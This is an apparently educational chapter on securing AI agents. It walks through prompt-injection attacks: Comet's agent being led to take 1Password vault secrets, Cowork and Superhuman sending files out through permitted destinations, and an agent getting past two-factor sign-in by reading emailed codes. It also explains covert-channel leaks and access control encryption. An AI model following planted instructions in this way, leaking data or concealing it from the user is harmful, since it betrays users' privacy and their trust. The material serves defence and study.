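Suppose instructions planted in a wine review send Giulia's agent to a shop run by an attacker. The shop has to identify itself to her wallet, so an unregistered shop should be rejected. An attacker with a registered company could pass this check. But if the company asks only whether Giulia is over 18, it learns almost nothing about her. The wallet also signs the proof for one recipient, so the company can't reuse it at another shop that checks who the recipient was.

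A request from an honest organisation can do more harm. An attacker could start opening an account at a real bank in Giulia's name and have the hijacked agent show her the bank's identity check as though it were part of the wine order. The bank is registered, and the proof is genuine and addressed to the bank. If she approves, the attacker may end up with an account in her name. The bank can make this harder by checking that the proof comes from the device where the application began. Otherwise, Giulia has to notice that a bank is requesting the proof for what looks like a wine order.

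The wallet can also make qualified electronic signatures, which have the same legal effect as handwritten ones in the EU. An absent-minded approval could therefore commit her to a loan. The wallet's log would show what she had approved and for whom, which would help her dispute the loan but wouldn't cancel it.

Biometric Update reports that a company can't register to request data from the wallet unless it is registered in an EU member state, even if it has European customers. An agent that books a room through a small American website may therefore still have to send a passport scan.

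Most of what people give an agent isn't a signed fact. An agent that answers email has to read the email, and one that compares two job offers needs the text of both. No issuer has signed a statement such as "the landlord wants an answer by Friday". Robb's Marketplace agent couldn't have used a proof instead of the pickup address, because the buyer needed the address to find the house.

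## The 1Password vault and the Comet browser: a hijacked agent with legitimate access

An AI agent sometimes has to use a secret that it doesn't need to know. For example, it may have to sign in to an airline's website to change a flight, but it doesn't need to read the password. Many people keep their passwords in a password manager such as 1Password, which encrypts them in a vault and fills them in on the right websites. In September 2025, 1Password announced a partnership with Perplexity, the company behind Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI agent. That November, researchers reported to both companies a way to use Comet's agent to attack a user's vault without breaking the encryption.

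### Two secrets and an encrypted vault

1Password encrypts and decrypts the vault on the user's own devices, and its server stores only the encrypted copy. According to the *Account password and Secret Key* chapter of 1Password's security white paper, nobody can decrypt that copy without both the account password, which the user memorises, and the Secret Key, which includes 26 random characters. The user's computer generates the Secret Key at sign-up and stores it.

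The software combines the two secrets into an unlock key. This key decrypts the user's private key, which decrypts the key to each vault, which decrypts the passwords inside.

Suppose a thief copies everything on the server and can test a million guesses a second. If the password alone protected the vault, the thief could try the billion most common passwords in 17 minutes. But without the right Secret Key, a correct password fails just like a wrong one. Each random character of the Secret Key has 31 possible values, which makes about 6 × 10³⁸ possible keys. Trying them all would take about 2 × 10²⁵ years for each password.

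1Password can't read the user's vault, whereas the operator of a Solid pod can read what the pod contains. But the vault's encryption protects better against someone who copies the server's data than against someone who controls the server. The web version of 1Password downloads its code from the company, so an intruder who controlled the server could send users a version that steals their secrets.

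1Password's *Beware of the leopard*, an appendix on the product's limits, explains that the Secret Key gives no protection if someone breaks into the user's device, because a copy is stored there. Malicious software that can read the device's memory while the vault is unlocked can also take the passwords. An agent that controls the browser can open the vault through the same screens as the user, so it doesn't need to read the device's memory.

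### What Comet could do in the user's session

Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* reports two demonstrations by Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. In both, the user asked Comet to deal with a meeting invitation, and text planted in the invitation redirected the agent. In the first, Comet opened the vault's website, found a saved login, revealed the password and sent it to the researchers' server. In the second, it took over the whole account by changing the password and sending out the new one, along with the email address and the Secret Key. Comet worked in the background and then gave the user a harmless-looking answer.

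The user had unlocked 1Password's browser extension earlier. In the configuration Zenity tested, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default and signed the browser in to the vault's website automatically.

Once the user unlocked the extension, anyone who controlled the browser could open the vault and see its contents decrypted on the screen. The password was still masked, but one click revealed it. The agent could also read the Secret Key, because the website shows it to a signed-in user. Without that key, a thief with a copy of the entire server could not have decrypted the vault.

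The hijacked agent sent the password out in an ordinary web request. A rule on outgoing traffic, like the one in Claude Cowork, might have blocked it. Zenity Labs notes that a second sign-in factor would have kept the attacker from using the stolen account details on another device, but not from copying passwords out of the unlocked vault.

After a takeover, the user would have to change the password of every account in the vault, as well as the 1Password account password. Changing the 1Password account password doesn't replace the underlying private key. An attacker who had kept a copy of that key and the secrets that open it could decrypt passwords added later if they obtained a newer copy of the encrypted vault.

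### Who was at fault

The companies had four months to respond before Zenity published its findings:

- **3 November 2025:** Zenity reports the problem to both companies.
- **24 November:** 1Password concludes that its product has no vulnerability, but plans to strengthen it.
- **4 December:** Perplexity acknowledges a vulnerability and says it is working on a fix.
- **30 January 2026:** 1Password publishes an advisory and new security options.
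- **13 February:** Perplexity introduces its own measures.
- **3 March:** Zenity discloses the attack publicly.

Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury says in the company's press release (2026) that this is "not a bug" but an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems. Zenity benefits from that view because it sells protection for all such systems, but the same press release also describes "critical vulnerabilities" in Comet.

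Hall and Sen (2026) call the attack an "ecosystem-level risk" in *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, and say it broke neither 1Password's cryptography nor its vault design. Their advisory doesn't mention Perplexity, but Zenity reports that 1Password traced the root cause to how Perplexity's Comet browser carries out actions. Perplexity accepted the finding and changed the browser.

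1Password is right about its cryptography, but its defaults made the attack much easier. It had promoted its extension to Comet users, and the extension opened the whole vault to whoever was controlling the browser. 1Password promises on its general security page to display or fill data only when the user tells it to, but the extension couldn't distinguish the user's clicks from Comet's. Perplexity probably deserves more of the blame, because its agent followed instructions in a stranger's invitation. But nobody knows how to prevent that reliably, so a company that connects a password vault to such an agent should expect it to happen.

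### Fixes that users had to switch on

The strongest protections against the vault attack were off by default when Zenity disclosed it.

| Protection | On by default in March 2026? | What it would have done |
|---|---|---|
| 1Password: option to disable automatic sign-in to the vault's website | No | Kept Comet from getting straight into the vault |
| 1Password: confirmation before filling a login | No | Asked the user before the extension filled a password |
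| Perplexity: list of websites where the agent can't work | No | Kept the agent out of the vault if the user had listed 1Password's site |
| Perplexity: block on files stored on the computer | Yes | Stopped a related attack on files, but not the attack on the vault |

Zenity Labs concludes that either the two 1Password settings together or Perplexity's list would have prevented the attack. Of the four protections, only the file block worked without any action by the user. The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that Zenity found a way around the first version of the block, so Perplexity had to fix it again in February.

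Perplexity also improved its detection of planted instructions and made the agent stricter about asking for confirmation. Zenity doesn't mention any setting users must change for either measure, but considers both less dependable because a new attack may get past them.

The researcher Guy Fischman separately reported another weakness in automatic sign-in. The extension signs the user in by passing authentication details to a web page, and it trusted more of 1Password's web addresses than necessary, including some marketing sites on outside platforms. 1Password found no sign that anyone had broken into those sites, and it cut the list of trusted addresses to the pages that handle sign-in.

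In July 2026, 1Password added Agentic Mode, which locks down the extension while an AI agent controls the browser. The agent can then use only the logins the user has approved for its task. Agentic Mode is on by default, according to Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude*. The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords* reports that it supports compatible agents besides Claude, but doesn't say whether Comet is one of them.

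### A broker that signs in for the agent

A credential broker is a separate program that keeps a secret and uses it for the agent. The agent names the credential it needs, such as "airline login", and the broker signs in. The secret never enters the model's context, as with the passwords that Meta stores for Muse.

1Password was already building such a system before Zenity's report. Nancy Wang (2025), in *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser*, announced a version for Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for AI agents, in October 2025. The version for Claude followed in July 2026. As 1Password describes it, signing in to an airline would go like this:

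1. Claude reaches the sign-in page and sends 1Password a request with the website's address and, if it likes, a short reason.
2. 1Password's desktop app shows the request and the matching login. The user approves it, picks another login or refuses.
3. The app sends the approved login to the browser extension, encrypted with keys for that Claude session only.
4. Claude stops reading the page. The extension checks that the address matches the one saved with the login, fills in the password and submits the form.
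5. If the sign-in succeeds, the password has left the page by the time Claude looks again. If it fails, the extension clears the form first.

Claude receives the login's title, username and saved web addresses, along with whether the sign-in worked. The extension discards the login when the session ends, or after nine hours at most.

The design still relies on Claude's software to stop reading at the right moment and to identify its sessions correctly. 1Password checks the desktop app's signature when the user first connects it, but this doesn't rule out an attacker compromising the app later. Even then, the user would have to approve each release of a password.

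In October 2026, 1Password (2026) announced a wider programme, 1Password for Agents, with partners including Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. Perplexity was among the companies still working on an integration.

*Introducing 1Password Credential Broker* (Malnick, 2026) describes a broker for businesses that gives an automated job only the credential it needs. The first version covered software-building jobs on GitHub, a website for storing code. In this version, the job receives the credential itself, and a database password could remain valid long after the job ends. 1Password plans to extend the broker to AI agents and issue them tokens that expire with the task.

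*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) proposes dividing the broker in two. The first part decides whether to grant a request but has no access to the credentials. The second issues short-lived credentials, but only after the first has signed an approval. An intruder in the first part could therefore approve bad requests but couldn't copy the stored credentials.

### Sixteen checks on a vault

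Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested Corvic Security Vault, a broker for API keys, in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. API keys are the secrets that programs use to sign in to online services. All five authors work for Corvic AI, which makes the broker.

In September 2026 the team ran two experiments in the sandbox where Corvic's agents execute code, one connected to GitHub and the other to FRED, a source of economic data. All 16 security checks gave the results the team had specified in advance. The code could use the GitHub account, but it couldn't find the key in its own settings, its prepared request or 12 common storage locations. The team also contacted three websites that send back whatever they receive, and none had received the key.

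The FRED connection failed because the vault put the key in a request header when it should have been in the web address. Nothing leaked, but an agent that needed the data couldn't have retrieved it.

These are useful checks of whether code in the sandbox can find a key. They don't test a hijacked agent, because nobody planted instructions for a model to follow. Kenney and colleagues consider such a test the most valuable next step. The checks also don't cover what happens if an approved website redirects a request to another site.

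They did estimate how much the vault reduces each threat, on a scale where 25 is the most serious. A secret pasted into a prompt falls from 25 to 4 and prompt injection from 25 to 12, but a connection with excessive permissions falls only from 20 to 15. These scores are their own judgements about their employer's product, so the exact values mean little. The small improvement for excessive permissions is easy to believe, because a key that can delete a project can still do so when a broker uses the key.

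### What a signed-in agent can still do

Someone who copies an airline password can sign in from anywhere until the user changes it, and can try the same password on other websites. With a broker, an attacker has to work through the agent while it is signed in, and can reach only what that account allows. This is much safer, but a hijacked agent could still cancel the flight or send out the passport number in the user's profile. 1Password lists this risk among those it accepts, and leaves the agent's behaviour after sign-in to the company that makes it.

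Zenity demonstrated similar problems in five AI browsers and extensions at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, according to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*. The researchers got the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser to make a user's private GitHub projects public, and got Claude's browser extension to send phishing emails from the user's account. A broker wouldn't have prevented either attack, because the agents were using accounts the user was already signed in to. Google fixed every flaw that Zenity reported in its browser. The other companies said they couldn't reproduce some of the flaws, already knew about them or didn't think they were worth fixing.

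Claude's extension also got past a second sign-in factor by waiting for one-time codes to arrive by email. An agent with access to the mailbox could probably reset some passwords the same way, without touching the vault. Keeping an agent out of the vault may therefore protect less than the user expects if the agent has access to their whole mailbox.

### Approval prompts and automatic locking

1Password's approval prompt for Claude appears in the desktop app, outside the web page that the agent is operating. The prompt works well if a hijacked agent requests a login unrelated to the task. For example, a user who asked for help with a meeting has good reason to refuse a request for a bank login.

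The approval prompt doesn't help if the attacker wants the same account that the user expects the agent to use. Suppose the user asks Claude to check in for a flight, and planted instructions tell it to cancel the booking. The prompt shows the same airline login in both cases, so the user has good reason to approve it. A second confirmation from the airline, with the words "cancel this flight", would be more useful because it would name the action.

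Sign-ins are rarer than the small actions that people learn to approve by reflex. 1Password says the frequency of its prompts may vary by integration. Engadget's *You can now grant Claude access to your 1Password credentials* reports that Claude can work across several signed-in websites without a new prompt at each step. Fewer prompts reduce the risk of careless clicks, but each approval covers more.

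Locking the vault is a firmer barrier. Hall and Sen explain that nobody, including an agent, can use a locked extension until the user unlocks it. However, 1Password's idle timer counts the minutes without keyboard, mouse or trackpad activity, so a person who types all afternoon can keep the vault unlocked while an agent works in the background.

A shorter timer leaves fewer hours in which an attack could succeed, but an attack may need very little time. At Black Hat, Zenity showed that a malicious invitation could take over a computer through Comet in about five seconds, using a flaw that Perplexity has since fixed. Locking the vault also doesn't sign the user out of other websites, so an agent can keep using any account that is already open.

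## Claude Cowork: files sent out through a permitted destination

Comet's agent could send a stolen password to the researchers' server because nothing limited which addresses it could contact. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, launched with such a limit on 12 January 2026. Two days later, the security company PromptArmor showed that a hijacked Cowork could still send a user's files to an attacker through an address on the permitted list.

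### An isolated machine and a list of addresses

Anthropic built Cowork for people who want help with folders, reports and spreadsheets. It didn't expect these users to judge whether a command was safe, so it wanted a fixed boundary that didn't depend on their approval.

The first version of Cowork ran entirely in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. On the real computer, it could see only the folder the user chose to share and Claude's own settings folder. The user's stored credentials stayed outside the virtual machine. No program outside the virtual machine was allowed to make exceptions.

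*Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) explains that, by default, Cowork could also contact only a specific list of internet domains. A filter checked the destination of each outgoing request and blocked any that was not on the list. If the agent tried to follow planted instructions to upload a file to an attacker's server, the upload would fail.

In a February 2026 test at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send login credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, little about it looked suspicious. A filter that didn't permit the address would have stopped all 24.

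### One address, many customers

Cowork's list of permitted destinations had to include Anthropic's own API, the service through which software uses Claude, because Cowork can't work without it. Anthropic's other customers use the same address and can also store files there. The credential sent with a request determines whose account a file goes to.

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a test in which a user shared a folder of property documents with Cowork, then gave it a file containing planted instructions. Cowork uploaded a loan estimate, with financial figures and partial social security numbers, to another customer's Anthropic account. The filter allowed the upload because the destination was on the permitted list, and Cowork did not ask the user for approval. This test used Claude Haiku, a small model, but in a separate test PromptArmor also extracted customer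 records through Opus 4.5, which was better at resisting planted instructions.

Anthropic already knew about the weakness, because the researcher Johann Rehberger had reported it in an earlier Claude product. Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it. When Cowork launched, the company advised users to keep sensitive files away from it and to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor quotes Willison's objection that this advice is unfair to people who don't program. He was right, and Anthropic had built the virtual machine because it didn't want to rely on those users' technical judgement.

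### What Anthropic changed

On 16 January, Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic had announced plans to update the virtual machine and how it interacts with the API. By May, Anthropic had put a proxy, a program that relays traffic, inside the virtual machine. The proxy lets a request through to Anthropic's API only if it carries the token issued to that machine for that session, so it rejects any other customer's credential. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere.

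Anthropic explains that the check had to happen on the user's side because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those sent by any other customer's software. The company added that the standard isolation software had been dependable and that its own filter had failed. However, *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that researchers demonstrated in July a way for Cowork to escape its isolation and reach files on a Mac, and that Anthropic has partially mitigated the problem.

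Cowork now runs on Anthropic's servers by default, mostly for practical reasons. Users disliked how much battery and disk space the virtual machine needed, and their tasks stopped when they closed their laptops, according to an Anthropic statement in Willison's *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (2026). On the Pro and Max plans, only tasks that began on the user's computer before 6 October still run there.

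Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes a temporary sandbox for each session, with a proxy outside it that the agent can't bypass or reconfigure. The proxy is safer there, since malicious code that took over the old virtual machine might have been able to tamper with a proxy inside it. The sandbox holds only tokens that expire within hours. The overview mentions a check on destinations but not on accounts, so it is unclear whether the earlier proxy's account check carried over to the cloud. The move also reduces privacy, because any local file that Cowork opens now goes to Anthropic's servers for processing.

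### Leaks from Copilot and Superhuman

A year before Cowork's launch, researchers at Aim Security found a similar problem in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. A single email could make Copilot send out confidential data that its user was allowed to read. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that the data left through a permitted Microsoft Teams service, which forwarded it to an outside server. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before public disclosure, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

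The email app Superhuman permitted a Google address that hosts both documents and online forms, which anyone can create to collect answers. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* reports that planted instructions could make the app's assistant send private emails to a stranger's form. The researchers extracted parts of more than 40 emails in one response. They also found that the assistant's web search could contact any address, so the list of permitted addresses didn't cover every route. PromptArmor reported the problem on Friday, 5 December 2025. Superhuman switched off the vulnerable features on Monday and released its first fix on Tuesday. PromptArmor reported a similar leak in OpenAI's Codex agent in April 2026, and OpenAI later fixed it.

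In all three products, checking the name of the service wasn't enough.

| Product | Permitted service | Who could receive the data | What the filter also needed to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowork | Anthropic's API | Another Anthropic customer | The account the request used |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A Microsoft Teams service | The owner of an outside server | Whether the request made Teams contact someone else |
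| Superhuman | Google's document site | The creator of a Google form | Whose form it was |

A rule on outgoing data therefore has to cover the destination, the account and the content of the request. Most simple filters can check only the destination.

### Why encryption hides the account

Web software normally encrypts what it sends. A simple filter can still read the name of the service, which the sender's software supplies when it opens the connection, but not the credential or the file. If Cowork uploads a loan estimate to its user's account and then to a stranger's, the filter detects two connections to Anthropic with about the same amount of data. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* warns that even the name may be misleading, because a simple filter cannot verify it.

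To check the account, a proxy has to decrypt the traffic. The owner installs the proxy's certificate on the agent's machine so the agent's software accepts the proxy as the other end of the connection. The proxy decrypts each request, checks it, and encrypts it again for the real service. Anyone who breaks into the proxy can read all the traffic, so it is a tempting target.

The proxy can also supply the credential itself, as a credential broker does. Suppose an agent files invoices with an online accounting service:

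1. The agent sends an invoice without a credential.
2. The proxy checks that its rules allow the service and the action. If the request contains a credential anyway, the proxy removes it.
3. The proxy adds the user's credential, which the agent never receives.
4. The service files the invoice in the user's account.

If planted instructions contain a stranger's credential, the proxy throws it away and the invoice still goes to the user's account.

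This would have stopped the Cowork leak, but supplying the right credential wouldn't have stopped Superhuman's, because a form sends its answers to whoever created it, even if the person filling it in is signed in as themselves. An agent could also save a file in the user's own online storage and then share it with an attacker. The proxy therefore also needs rules about recipients and actions, such as "upload to this folder, but don't share".

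Rules about content are the hardest to write. A program can easily block a message that contains the user's passport number in its usual form, but it can't reliably recognise every way a language model might describe the user's illness. Access control encryption passes every message through a sanitizer, whatever the message contains, while CaMeL relies on labels that follow the data.

### The confinement problem

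Lampson (1973) described this difficulty long before AI agents, in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. A customer who runs somebody else's program on private data can prevent it from reading anything else, but the program may still pass that data to the program's owner. Lampson called the task of preventing this the confinement problem. A program that calculates wrongly leaves a wrong answer as evidence, but a leak usually leaves no sign. Cowork's users would also have had trouble noticing a leak, because a log of the upload would have shown an ordinary request to a permitted service.

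A simple solution is total isolation, in which the confined program may not call any other program. Lampson considered this impractical, because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak information. Under his more useful rule, a confined program may call another program only if that program is also confined or the customer trusts it.

To trust the other program here, the customer must believe both that it won't leak the data and that it won't help the confined program leak it. Anthropic's API and the Teams service didn't meet the second condition. Neither was malicious, but each would send data to a third party on request.

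Lampson also showed that a program can leak data without sending a file or a message. The program's owner has to receive a bill for its work, and the program can encode information in the amount. The customer might shrink the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits" by restricting the form of the bill, but eliminating it is much harder.

Lampson defines a covert channel as one that was not intended for communication at all. For example, one program can vary how heavily it uses the computer while another measures the resulting slowdown. The signal may be faint and slow, but as long as there is some effect, a suitable code can get the message through.

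### A phone number in ten page visits

The same thing can happen with an agent that is allowed to open only pages on a permitted list, even if it sends no text and uploads no file. For example, the list might have 16 pages, and an attacker might be able to see which of them the agent opens.

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Four bits can distinguish 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possibilities, so one choice among 16 pages carries 4 bits. Ten such choices carry 40 bits, enough for about 1.1 trillion different messages. A ten-digit phone number takes only about 33 bits, because there are 10 billion possible numbers. A hijacked agent could therefore reveal a phone number in ten visits by choosing one of 16 pages each time.

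| What the agent reveals | Bits | Choices among 16 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the user has a heart condition | 1 | 1 |
| A ten-digit phone number | About 33 | 9 |
| A random 128-bit encryption key | 128 | 32 |
| A one-megabyte scan of a passport | 8 million | 2 million |

At one page a second, leaking the passport scan would take 23 days and leaking the phone number would take nine seconds. These figures assume that the attacker sees every visit and that the agent follows the code without mistakes, so a real leak would probably be slower.

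Shortening the list from 16 pages to 4 only about doubles the number of visits needed to send the phone number, from 9 to 17, because each choice still carries 2 bits. Limiting the number of visits does more to protect large files. If the proxy allows 20 visits a day among the 16 pages, the page choices can carry at most 80 bits a day. At that rate, the passport scan would take about 270 years to send, but the phone number would still get out on the first day.

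Lampson's remedy, which he called masking, is to let the customer decide everything the program puts into a channel. For the web agent, the user could fix the pages and their order before the agent reads anything private, and the proxy could open them at fixed times. The visits would then reveal nothing about the data. But an agent that can't choose pages based on what it has just read can't do much research or compare hotels. Lampson accepted that full enforcement might take a lot of resources, and suggested limiting a channel's capacity as a less demanding alternative for customers who can tolerate a small leak.

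That is a sensible aim for most people. Permitted-address lists block the easiest routes out, and a proxy that checks accounts blocks more. Together with limits on volume, they can make it impractical to steal a whole folder. But they can't guarantee that a diagnosis or a phone number stays private while a hijacked agent can still affect something an attacker can observe. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every such channel in even a moderately complex system, and an agent connected to the web, a mailbox and a calendar is more complex than that.

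Companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan get a stricter default, with no network access from Cowork's sandbox. But Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* cautions that isolation doesn't change what Claude can do through access the user has granted. If the user has connected a mailbox and allowed Cowork to send from it, a hijacked agent can email the loan estimate.

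## Access control encryption: using cryptography to restrict sending

A proxy must be able to read the agent's traffic to check more than addresses. Access control encryption instead uses the encryption itself to limit sending. A component between the sender and the recipient turns any message to a forbidden recipient into random numbers, without being able to read the message or tell who sent it.

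### No read-up, no write-down

The rules behind this idea come from military computing. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force concluded from test break-ins that it was futile to repair computer systems one flaw at a time, and it wanted a mathematical definition of a secure system. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, published the first results of that work. In simplified form, the model they developed gives every user a level, such as public, secret or top secret, and has two rules:

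- **No read-up.** Nobody may read data from a higher level.
- **No write-down.** Nobody may send data to a lower level.

Without a ban on writing to lower security levels, someone with top-secret access could copy a secret into a public file, perhaps by mistake or because a virus had infected their computer. A hijacked AI agent poses the same danger as an infected computer.

### Why ordinary encryption restricts only reading

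Ordinary, identity-based and attribute-based encryption can all restrict who reads a message. But they let anyone encrypt any message to anyone, and a dishonest sender can skip the encryption and send the secret as plain text.

Signatures don't solve this, because they rely on the recipient to check each message and ignore forbidden senders. A recipient who wants the stolen data has no reason to check.

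A filter that lets through only properly encrypted messages would still let a sender leak information. Encryption uses random numbers, so the same message has many possible ciphertexts. *Unconditionally Secure Access Control Encryption* (Li and Chow, 2023) describes a sender who encrypts a harmless message repeatedly until the first bit of the ciphertext matches the bit they want to pass to an accomplice. This takes two attempts on average. Sending ten bits in one ciphertext would take about a thousand attempts, which is very little work for a computer. The accomplice can read these bits directly from the ciphertext without a key.

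*On Access Control Encryption without Sanitization* (Boschini, Damgård and Orlandi, 2022) cites a well-known result that practically every encryption scheme allows some hidden signalling of this kind unless a trusted party processes the ciphertexts in transit.

### Senders, receivers and the sanitizer

*Access Control Encryption* (Damgård, Haagh and Orlandi, 2016) introduced a scheme with such a party, called the sanitizer. Its example is a company with a top-secret military project, where a researcher must not be able to send classified information to an intern.

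The company writes its policy as a function P(i, j), which is 1 if sender i may write to receiver j and 0 otherwise. A trusted key issuer gives each sender an encryption key and each receiver a decryption key. The sanitizer has a key of its own. It runs a randomised calculation on every message and publishes the result where all the receivers can see it. The scheme has to meet three requirements:

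- **Correctness.** If P(i, j) = 1, receiver j can read what sender i encrypts.
- **The no-read rule.** If P(i, j) = 0, receiver j learns nothing about an honest sender's message, even with the sanitizer's help. The sanitizer learns neither the message nor the sender's identity.
- **The no-write rule.** If the policy forbids every sender in one group from writing to any receiver in another, the senders can't pass the receivers any information, even if all of them cheat and work together.

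Damgård and colleagues define the no-write rule precisely with a guessing game like the one for attribute-based encryption. The attacker makes a ciphertext in any way they like. The sanitizer then processes either that ciphertext or an honest encryption of a random message. The attacker sees the result and guesses which one the sanitizer processed.

Cryptography can't achieve this alone. If the researcher has another internet connection, they can email the secret to the intern. Something outside the cryptography has to force all outgoing traffic through the sanitizer, including traffic that a designer might easily forget. A NIST control reproduced in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) covers routing and DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, as well as ordinary messages.

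The sanitizer must also be honest, because a corrupt one could forward the secret unchanged. Damgård and colleagues suggest reducing this risk by sending each message through several sanitizers in a row.

With access control encryption, whoever runs the sanitizer learns only when someone sent a message and how long it was. A company could therefore pay an outside firm to run it without revealing its internal communications. Since all traffic passes through the sanitizer anyway, it would be simpler to give it the policy and have it block forbidden messages, which is roughly how operating systems and proxies with lists of permitted addresses work. But senders would then have to identify themselves, and the operator would learn the policy and who writes to whom.

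### How a forbidden message becomes random

The simplest version has a single role, such as "people who may receive project reports". It uses a form of encryption that lets the sanitizer add two encrypted numbers, or multiply an encrypted number by one it knows, without learning what the encrypted numbers are.

Every permitted sender has a secret number, ek, and the sanitizer has a matching number, rk. To send a message m, the sender encrypts ek and m separately and sends both ciphertexts. The sanitizer picks a random number s and calculates an encryption of

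(ek − rk) × s + m.

Suppose rk is 7 and the message is 4, with all arithmetic modulo 11. For a permitted sender, ek is also 7. The bracket is then zero, so the message is still 4 whatever s is.

A sender without permission doesn't know the 7 and has to put in something else, say 5. If s is 3, the result is (5 − 7) × 3 + 4 = −2, which is 9 modulo 11. The receiver decrypts the ciphertext and gets 9 instead of 4. Other values of s give other results:

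| s | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 4 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

The row contains every number from 0 to 10 exactly once. A different message would put the same numbers in a different order. A receiver who gets a 9 therefore learns nothing about the message, even if the sender and receiver agreed on a code beforehand.

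The receiver's decryption key doesn't help the sender either, because it is unrelated to the 7. A cheating sender would guess the 7 once in 11 attempts, but real keys are far too long to guess. The sanitizer doesn't learn whether the keys matched, so it can't tell whether the message it passed on is still readable.

### Why the sanitizer also changes the ciphertext

The calculation preserves a permitted sender's message, so the sender might still try to signal to an accomplice who has no decryption key. The accomplice can't read the message but might learn something from the ciphertext itself.

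In a toy version of ElGamal, one of the encryption methods Damgård and colleagues use, the message 4 has eleven possible ciphertexts, including the pairs (4, 12) and (9, 3). The sender and the accomplice could agree that a pair starting with 4 means "yes". To prevent this, the sanitizer re-randomises each ciphertext, replacing it with a different encryption of the same message.

The sanitizer takes a random encryption of zero, such as (8, 6), and multiplies it entry by entry with the pair (4, 12), keeping the remainders after division by 23. Since 4 × 8 = 32 and 12 × 6 = 72, the result is (9, 3). A receiver with the key still gets the message 4. The accomplice sees a pair that depends on the sanitizer's random choice, so it no longer carries the agreed signal.

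### One slot for every role

For a policy with several roles, Damgård and colleagues run one copy of the scheme for each. A message then has a slot for every role. The sender encrypts the message in the slots they have keys for and fills the others with random numbers. With three security levels, the slots look like this:

| Sender's level | Public slot | Secret slot | Top-secret slot |
|---|---|---|---|
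| Public | Message | Message | Message |
| Secret | Random | Message | Message |
| Top secret | Random | Random | Message |

Each receiver can decrypt only the slot for their own level. A top-secret receiver can therefore read messages from all three levels, while a public receiver can read only public ones. If a top-secret sender puts a message in the public slot anyway, the sanitizer turns it into a random number.

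The ciphertext grows with the number of roles. On a typical elliptic curve, a slot takes up about 128 bytes and carries about 32 bytes of message. With 1,000 roles, encrypting 32 bytes takes about 128 kilobytes, and encrypting a one-megabyte passport scan would take about four gigabytes.

Large files are usually encrypted with a symmetric key, and a slower method is used only to encrypt that key. This doesn't work here because the sanitizer would have to pass on the encrypted file unchanged, so a dishonest sender could put anything in it.

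### Smaller messages and a sanitizer without secrets

The 2016 paper also contains a scheme with much shorter ciphertexts. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a very demanding method of hiding how a program works. In *Access Control Encryption for Equality, Comparison, and More*, Fuchsbauer, Gay and colleagues judged it impractical at the time.

Their 2017 scheme relies only on more standard assumptions about pairings. It supports a limited set of policies, such as "the same level" or "this level or higher", which is enough for Bell and LaPadula's rules. The size of a ciphertext grows with the number of binary digits in an identity, so a million identities need only 20 digits, whereas the original scheme would need a million slots.

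In this newer scheme, the sender attaches a zero-knowledge proof that they used a key signed by the issuer, and the sanitizer rejects any message without a valid proof. The sanitizer doesn't need a secret key for this, so to break the no-write rule, an attacker would have to take control of the sanitizer and change what it does. In the 2016 schemes, an attacker could break the rule by copying the sanitizer's key.

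Kim and Wu's 2017 paper, *Access Control Encryption for General Policies from Standard Assumptions*, showed how to support any policy without obfuscation. The sender encrypts the message together with their identity and the issuer's signature on that identity. The sanitizer's key only lets it check the signature and re-encrypt the message for the permitted receivers, without seeing the identity or the message. When the issuer makes a receiver's key, it can also decide which senders that receiver may hear from, so an organisation can add people later.

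Li and Chow point out that this flexibility requires heavy computation. Kim and Wu also report that Badertscher and colleagues were strengthening the security definitions at the same time to cover attackers who can get ciphertexts of their choice decrypted, and were adapting the scheme of Fuchsbauer and colleagues to meet the stronger definitions.

*Cross-Domain Access Control Encryption* (Wang and Chow, 2021) keeps the ciphertext the same size however many roles there are. It also gives senders and receivers separate key issuers, which suits two companies that don't want to share one. *Cross-Domain Attribute-Based Access Control Encryption* (Sedaghat and Preneel, 2021) builds on this with policies based on attributes. In its tests, encryption took about 15 milliseconds, decryption about 45, and a ciphertext was 1,047 bytes.

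That is fast enough for email between a few dozen people. A large shared service would be harder, because the sanitizer sends every message to everyone. If 10,000 users each sent 100 messages a day, each receiver would have to try to decrypt a million messages, which would take more than twelve hours at 45 milliseconds each.

A large quantum computer would break the ElGamal version and the schemes that use pairings. Li and Chow mention lattice-based alternatives. Their own scheme, which uses random matrices, stays secure no matter how much computing power an attacker has. But their security definition, unlike the 2016 one, doesn't let the attacker collect sanitized versions of many chosen messages.

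### Doing without the sanitizer

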